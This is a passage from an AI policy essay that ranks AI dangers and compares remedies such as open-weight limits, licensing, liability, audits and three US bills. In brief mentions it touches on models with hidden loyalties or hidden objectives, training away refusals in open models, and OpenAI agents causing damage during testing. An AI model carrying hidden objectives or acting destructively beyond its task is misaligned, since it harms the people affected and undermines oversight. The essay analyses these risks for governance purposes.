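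The Delphi panel may also be too pessimistic about all the risks. Even with practical efforts, it gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave lower estimates in May and June 2026, according to Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. If such an event happened, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031. Together these estimates imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031, for any cause involving AI. The Delphi panel gave a higher chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. It also counted intangible harms, but that can explain only part of the gap.

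Forecasting Research also asked about a catastrophe in which AI killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progressed slowly until 2030, remaining a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050. If AI matched or surpassed the best humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert put it at 5%. In that faster scenario, the median expert also gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

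Putting these forecasts into the earlier calculation gives a rough ranking. The forecast catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people. With rapid progress, a 5% chance of it means 40 million expected deaths, or 2 billion cut-offs at 50 per death. The two smallest of the eight democracies, Canada and Italy, have about 100 million people together, so a 25% chance that both become authoritarian means 25 million people expected to live under authoritarian rule. At one cut-off per person per year, authoritarian rule would have to last 80 years to equal the catastrophe. If the two countries were the United States and Japan, 17 years would be enough.

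On these numbers, catastrophe and political power are of similar importance, and which matters more depends on which countries are affected and for how long. But the forecast about democracies doesn't isolate the danger from AI companies, because elected leaders could dismantle a democracy without any particular company's help, and some of the 25% would exist without AI.

Wrongful decisions rank far lower. At 100,000 a year, they would total about 2.4 million by 2050. Even with slow progress, the forecast catastrophe would count as 400 million, more than 160 times as much. The figure of 100,000 is invented and may well be too low, since Robodebt alone affected over 400,000 people in one fairly small country, but multiplying it by ten would still leave a wide gap. Anyone who puts present harms first therefore has to reject the forecasts, the weights, or the idea of adding harms together. Rejecting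 the forecasts isn't absurd, given how much wording can change them.

The public seems less interested than the experts in ranking the dangers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many say the same of protecting workers.

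### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Adding up the dangers one by one assumes that they are independent. Kasirzadeh (2024) challenges that assumption in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. On the "decisive" view, an existential catastrophe would be a sudden, large event, such as a superintelligent system wiping out humanity while pursuing a badly chosen goal. On the "accumulative" view, many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until one more shock caused an irreversible collapse.

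Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and AI-related disruptions take away five points a year. It stays healthy if repairs and reforms can restore up to six points a year, but if they restore only four, it loses a point a year and has 40 left after 60 years. A 45-point crisis that it would have survived at the start then destroys it. Someone assessing each disruption separately would have missed the danger, because no single one was catastrophic.

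Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Constant surveillance makes people afraid to speak. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve, since people who trust neither the news nor the government are unlikely to cooperate in an emergency.

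The scenario is plausible as a story but doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from world wars, famines and pandemics, often by building stronger institutions afterwards. The theory's central question is whether AI does damage faster than people can repair it, and nobody has measured either rate. The scenario also includes engineered pathogens, which could cause a decisive catastrophe by themselves, so it's hard to tell how much of the danger comes from lesser harms accumulating.

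*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* makes a more modest claim, which doesn't depend on a collapse. It uses Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that isn't itself an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely or harder to deal with. War between great powers is the standard example, because it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. The paper argues that AI already acts as a risk factor by spreading falsehoods, encouraging rivalry between states and making large companies harder to govern.

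Its evidence for the last of these is a 2021 dispute in Australia. When the government proposed making platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides later reached an agreement. The case shows that a company can pressure an elected government by threatening to withhold a service. It is weaker evidence of existential risk, because the dispute was about money and Australia got through it easily. The same threat would be more serious if a government were trying to make a company switch off a dangerous model that the country's hospitals and tax office depended on.

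### How one danger can cause another

A company that answers to nobody has less reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a safety test costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $20 billion accident by half a percentage point. On average the test saves society $100 million, so it is worth doing. But if the company expects to pay only a fifth of the damage, the test saves it just $20 million, and a company that cares only about profit will skip it. Power makes this worse if it lets the company limit its liability, keep investigators out or threaten to leave.

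In a study by Saeri and colleagues, experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all the AI risks considered, but held developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues think this fits what economists call moral hazard quite well. Aviation has a similar division, since passengers die in crashes that engineers and regulators are supposed to prevent, but it also has compulsory standards and a long record of enforcing them.

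A market with many powerful developers can also be dangerous. If each has a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one accident is about 5% with five developers and 18% with twenty. Competition may also raise each developer's risk by discouraging it from stopping to test. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement from July, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, although OpenAI was still competing.

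Both arguments can be right, because one is about whether a company is held accountable for the harm it does, and the other is about how many companies there are and how hard they compete. A single developer with no outside supervision might have a 6% chance of an accident each year, while five closely supervised developers at 1% each would have a combined chance of about 5%. The number of companies is therefore a poor guide to how safe an industry is.

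A serious AI accident could itself concentrate power, because a frightened public might accept emergency measures it would normally resist, such as placing all frontier AI under one agency or a few approved companies. The Patriot Act, which greatly expanded American surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The National Security Agency later relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and the public didn't learn of this until 2013. Whoever controlled AI after an emergency might also find reasons to keep their new powers, and might be much harder to remove.

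Governments could begin restricting AI without a disaster. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction could be a reasonable use of public authority, but it would concentrate power if officials could decide in secret who got access, or if they kept the strongest models for themselves.

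Disasters sometimes make powerful companies more accountable instead. The drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, and in 1962 the US Congress responded by requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked. In the weeks after an accident, legislators tend to turn to whichever plan already exists, so the accident's effect on power depends partly on what people proposed beforehand.

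These links also affect the earlier calculation. If concentrated power makes a catastrophe twice as likely, the harm from that catastrophe is partly due to concentrated power. Adding up the dangers would then count some harm twice, and their ranking would depend on whether each harm counts toward its immediate cause or an earlier one.

### Attempts to unite the two camps

Several writers have used these connections to argue that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms should stop treating each other as rivals. Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative view can reconcile the two groups, because it makes surveillance, manipulation and lost jobs part of the study of existential risk. Hinton described this division in a 2023 interview with CNN, when he said that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he didn't think were "existentially serious".

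Hinton's side can accept this kind of unity more easily than Gebru's can, because it puts present harms on the agenda only to the extent that they threaten civilisation. People who work on faulty benefits or hiring software may not want to defend that work as a way of preventing some other harm.

A political version of the argument avoids this problem. It holds that both kinds of harm have the same cause, the power of a few AI companies to make decisions that affect everyone without anyone's consent. On this view, the companies impose risks on other people whether their products are stupid or superintelligent. The two camps could then work together to curb the companies for different reasons, as environmentalists with very different philosophies have sometimes cooperated. The Delphi results give this argument some support, since the experts held developers highly responsible for nearly all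 24 risks.

But companies' power doesn't cause every danger. Governments ran the worst of the benefits scandals. A terrorist who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need a dominant company's help, and researchers at a well-run public laboratory could still lose control of a model they didn't understand. A coalition that treated corporate power as the sole cause would overlook these cases, or would have to define power too broadly to explain any particular danger.

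Both camps have reasons to support access for independent investigators, protection for employees who speak out, and liability for harm, but they would disagree about how to use these policies. If a new regulator could afford only one team of investigators, Hinton's supporters would probably send it to a frontier company's data centre, while Gebru's would probably send it to a benefits office.

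## Where protection against one danger increases another

A rule that keeps a powerful AI model away from terrorists also keeps it away from nearly everyone else, which gives an advantage to whoever still has it. Releasing the model to everyone removes that advantage but also helps the terrorists. Most of the main remedies involve a similar trade-off, and its severity depends on their details.

### Limits on open-weight models

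In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open weights (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, but Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not.

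Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and many start-ups build their products on free models. A start-up lobbyist said in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) that a ban "would be an existential threat to hundreds of companies". Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its sales.

Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, denied this and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than America's, which he said a ban on American companies using Chinese models wouldn't prevent. But he wanted mandatory safety tests for all models, open or closed, before release. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that Anthropic wanted to ban everything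 that makes open models good.

The disagreement is partly about what a test would measure. Suppose an open model and a closed model could both help a novice make a dangerous virus. The closed model's developer can filter requests and cancel accounts, so that model might pass. Anyone who downloads the open model can train away its refusals, so it should pass only if it lacks the ability. The same test would therefore block the release of open models above a certain level of ability, while companies could keep selling equally capable closed models. Amodei is right that he isn't asking for a ban on open models, but Masnick's concern that the most useful ones might disappear is fair.

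Limits on open models would reduce misuse only where governments can enforce them. A criminal can download Kimi K3 even if the law restricts American companies. Limits would also keep capable agents away from people who run them carelessly, but would make it harder for outsiders to study how models fail. When Anthropic tested whether teams could find a model's hidden objective, only those that could examine its parameters and training data succeeded. Open models can also help people challenge important decisions. If an open model was used to decide a claim, the claimant's lawyer can rerun that exact model, whereas the supplier of a closed model may have changed it by then.

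### Restricted access to the strongest models

A company can also restrict access without any law, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it paused general releases of new frontier models. Such a pause mostly delays public access to dangerous abilities. If open models trail by six to ten months on difficult work, an ability that one company withholds may reach the public within a year anyway.

That time is valuable if people use it to prepare. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had found weaknesses in encryption now in use. The companies withheld their methods, which gives organisations a chance to upgrade their encryption before attackers learn the methods.

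A company that pauses releases can keep using its new model itself, which widens the gap between insiders and everyone else. Konwinski complains of a "permissioned frontier", in which universities produced many of the breakthroughs behind modern AI but can barely get access to the best systems built on them. Governments can also withhold permission. When the US government pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June, the company made much the same case for access as the July letter did, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026).

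### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a much broader case against restricting access. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and people to remain in control of it. They use the term "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can get powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open weights.

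"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that policies limiting who can obtain powerful AI would be nearly impossible to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh, and criminals would ignore the rules. The essay argues that these policies would also leave fewer suppliers, so one flaw could affect a great many users, as happened when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. A society that relied on keeping AI out of the wrong hands would also have few other defences if somebody stole a model.

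Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can build models that nobody can misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email can't determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would rely mainly on spam filters, secure browsers and checks on people who buy dangerous biological materials. Defenders also need good AI, since it can find software flaws before attackers do.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends policies to build resilience, and many of them would help however AI develops. These include research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The paper also recommends promoting competition and open models, and having several regulators instead of one. It acknowledges that these last measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so it advises policymakers to pursue them cautiously and be ready to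 change course.

The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a company can release a withheld model later but can't take back parameters it has published. In June, Amodei wanted governments to be able to have dangerous releases "blocked or reversed", Axios reported, but reversal works only for closed models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nobody can control how open models spread. If they turn out to be wrong about superintelligence, nobody will be able to undo the release of open models, which is what they would most need to undo.

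An AI model cannot be recalled once it is published. This is a much stronger reason for testing and short delays than for keeping AI permanently in a few hands, because a monopoly may also be hard to undo. A delay of six months is unlikely to create a permanent monopoly.

The record so far partly supports their case. In 2026 a careful maintainer stopped the attack on an open-source project during the British test, the kind of defence they recommend. But they argued that organisations wouldn't trust AI with important decisions until it had proved itself on lesser ones. Years before they wrote, Australia had applied Robodebt's faulty arithmetic to hundreds of thousands of people without any such proof. In 2026 OpenAI's agents did their damage while the company was still testing them.

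Some people accept the policy but not the forecast. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the comparison with earlier technologies but agrees that slowing defensive uses of AI would be a mistake. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell points out that the original essay's argument doesn't extend to laws about AI's present harms. Someone could therefore oppose limits on open models and still support strict rules for benefits software.

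Resilience also requires governments to do things they have long neglected. In a 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor blame this neglect on sclerosis in the federal government, and say it is easier to justify intervening in AI companies than in society at large. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may have to take harsher and less effective measures. That is a good reason to start now, but regulators can't rely on these defences until they are built.

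### Licences and a single national project

Licensing is supposed to stop dangerous models before their release, so it depends on how well and how quickly officials can test them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that such a requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the government's testing centre, CAISI. Suppose CAISI has two teams that each need six weeks to test a model, so it can test about 17 a year. If five developers each submit six models in a year, CAISI must either keep 13 waiting or test models less thoroughly.

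Licensing also lets officials trade approvals for favours. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but the company could still sell to everyone else. If it had needed a licence for each model, the president might have been able to shut it down. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would reduce this danger.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. Merging the American developers into a single government-led project would end the race between them and leave fewer sites to guard. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs from the original Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. An openly national project might also push China to develop AI faster.

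The danger to political freedom is more serious. A single project would have the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear, and no rival model would be good enough to check its models for hidden loyalties. Shared control by Congress, the courts or several allied governments would help, but only if they understood what the project was doing.

### Breaking up companies and building public computing power

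Splitting a frontier developer in two would give customers another supplier, but it would also add a competitor to the race. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping AI under control, said when he resigned in 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Felstead cites this as evidence that competition can erode safety. He also cites the research organisation RAND, which says the market for these models has features of a natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. In that case, one of the two new companies might outgrow the other.

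Splitting companies by line of business may work better. For example, if Google had to sell its cloud business, it would no longer be both a supplier to Anthropic and a competitor, and the sale wouldn't create another frontier developer. Neither kind of break-up would do much about faulty benefits software.

Public computing power would weaken the companies' position without breaking them up. Konwinski proposes a research commons, where scientists from universities and industry would share powerful computers and access to the best models. He compares it to the early internet, which researchers built on protocols that no company owned. He thinks more independent researchers would make AI safer, because they could find mistakes that the companies missed. He concedes that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets.

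A public cluster much smaller than a leading AI company's could still support serious research a little behind the frontier. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would be under 1% of what Anthropic was using in December 2025. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about 17 days and one like GPT-5 in about six months, based on Epoch AI's rough figures. These estimates leave out experiments and failed runs, which can take more computing power than the final run.

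Whoever runs a computing cluster would have to decide who can use it, and a government could favour its friends. If researchers published a dangerous model, nobody could recall it, just as nobody could recall one that a company had published.

### Liability

Liability doesn't require anyone to approve a company's models in advance. It is also less likely than licensing to give one official control over the whole industry, because judges and juries decide each case. It works best when victims can show what hurt them and the defendant can afford to pay.

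Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media. It is fairly easy to show that faulty brakes caused a crash, but researchers still dispute what social media does to its users. Many harms from AI will probably be as hard to trace as those of social media. For example, a job applicant who hears nothing back may never learn that software rejected the application.

A catastrophe creates a different problem, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most $2 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and help pay for one another's large accidents, although the law also caps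 what they owe.

Liability could also discourage developers from publishing open models. To avoid this, a law could make them liable only for carelessness before the release, such as skipping tests for dangerous abilities.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills shifted from liability toward transparency after the fight over California's SB 1047. Liability has since returned to the debate. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that holding companies liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption for those that follow the rules, would give their other duties consequences.

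### Measures that guard against several dangers

Some measures reduce one danger without making another much worse. Independent auditors could check a developer's sandboxes and its safeguards against misuse, and search its training data for signs of a hidden loyalty. They could also check benefits systems. If they had checked 100 of Michigan's fully automated fraud findings at random, they would have found about 85 mistakes without waiting for anyone to appeal.

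Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results, according to Capitol Releases. But competition can also reward leniency when companies hire their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose products they rated, and gave top ratings to many that later failed. A public body could avoid this by assigning the auditors and publishing their findings. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could also run the tests itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

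Protecting whistleblowers takes few resources and helps against nearly every danger. An engineer might report secret changes to a model's training, and a civil servant might report that a debt scheme is illegal. A confidential channel to a regulator would let them do so without publishing dangerous technical details. But this protection will help less if AI takes over most of the work inside a company or ministry, because fewer employees will see anything worth reporting.

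Governments could also require companies to disclose how they use their most capable models internally, including who has access and whether the models are helping to build their successors. Disclosure would make it harder for a small group to keep a powerful model to itself, and would help regulators know where to look for accidents. Publishing every detail might help people steal the models, so companies could give the details to the regulator, which could publish a summary. Government agencies could similarly publish a list of the software they use in consequential decisions.

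A right of appeal protects people from faulty decisions, but Robodebt showed that individual appeals aren't enough. A better law would make an agency suspend a method once tribunals had repeatedly rejected it. AI companies need a right of appeal too, so that a regulator can't block a model for political reasons. In an emergency, the regulator's order to block a model could take effect at once, and a court could review it within days.

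### The three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests, and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic's own draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act, and Hashim (2026) criticised it in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

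| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who decides | Regulator can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Regulator must approve each advanced model before release | Commerce secretary can block models that look unacceptably dangerous |
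| Who is exempt | Smaller developers had lighter duties in the July version | Developers of less advanced models | Developers of less advanced models |
| Who can sue | No new rule reported | No new rule reported | Outsiders harmed by a model's unintended actions |

The MONITOR Act would revive licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, before governments turned to published safety plans. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. That could be an improvement if the law made officials explain their refusals.

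The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address models that companies use only internally, because evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to keep overseeing AI research. These powers would give a lot of control to a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process", which would have to include a court willing to overrule the secretary.

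The bill's liability rule concerns unintended actions, so it would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but perhaps not a criminal's deliberate use of a model to break into a hospital. The secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the bill's protections would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

Exemptions based on company size can leave gaps in regulation. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act applied only to frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That threshold would exempt start-ups, but also a rich laboratory with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, raised about $2 billion in 2025 without a product. Such a company would find it harder to stay below a threshold based on spending or computing power.

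None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI. Leaving these state laws in place means more paperwork for developers, but a company or president would have to win over several regulators instead of one. State laws will also remain the main American protection for people facing automated decisions about jobs or benefits, which the bills barely address.

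### Remedies compared

The table shows how each remedy would likely affect each danger. "Disputed" means that informed people disagree about whether the effect would occur or be large enough to matter.

| Remedy | Accidents | Misuse | Concentrated power | Harm from consequential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on open-weight models | Lower (disputed) | Lower (disputed) | Higher | Little change |
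| Restricted access to the strongest models | Lower (disputed) | Lower for a time | Higher | Little change |
| Licensing | Lower if testers can keep up | Lower (disputed) | Higher (disputed) | Little change |
| Single government-led project | Disputed | Lower (disputed) | Higher | Little change |
| Splitting up frontier developers | Higher (disputed) | Little change | Lower (disputed) | Little change |
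| Public computing power | Lower (disputed) | Higher if researchers publish dangerous models | Lower | Little change |
| Liability | Lower, except for the largest accidents | Lower (disputed) | Little change | Lower if victims can prove the cause |
| Independent audits answerable to the public | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower if they cover agencies and employers |
| Whistleblower protection | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
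| Disclosure of internal use | Lower | Little change | Lower | Lower if it covers agencies |
| Rights of appeal | Little change | Little change | Lower | Lower |
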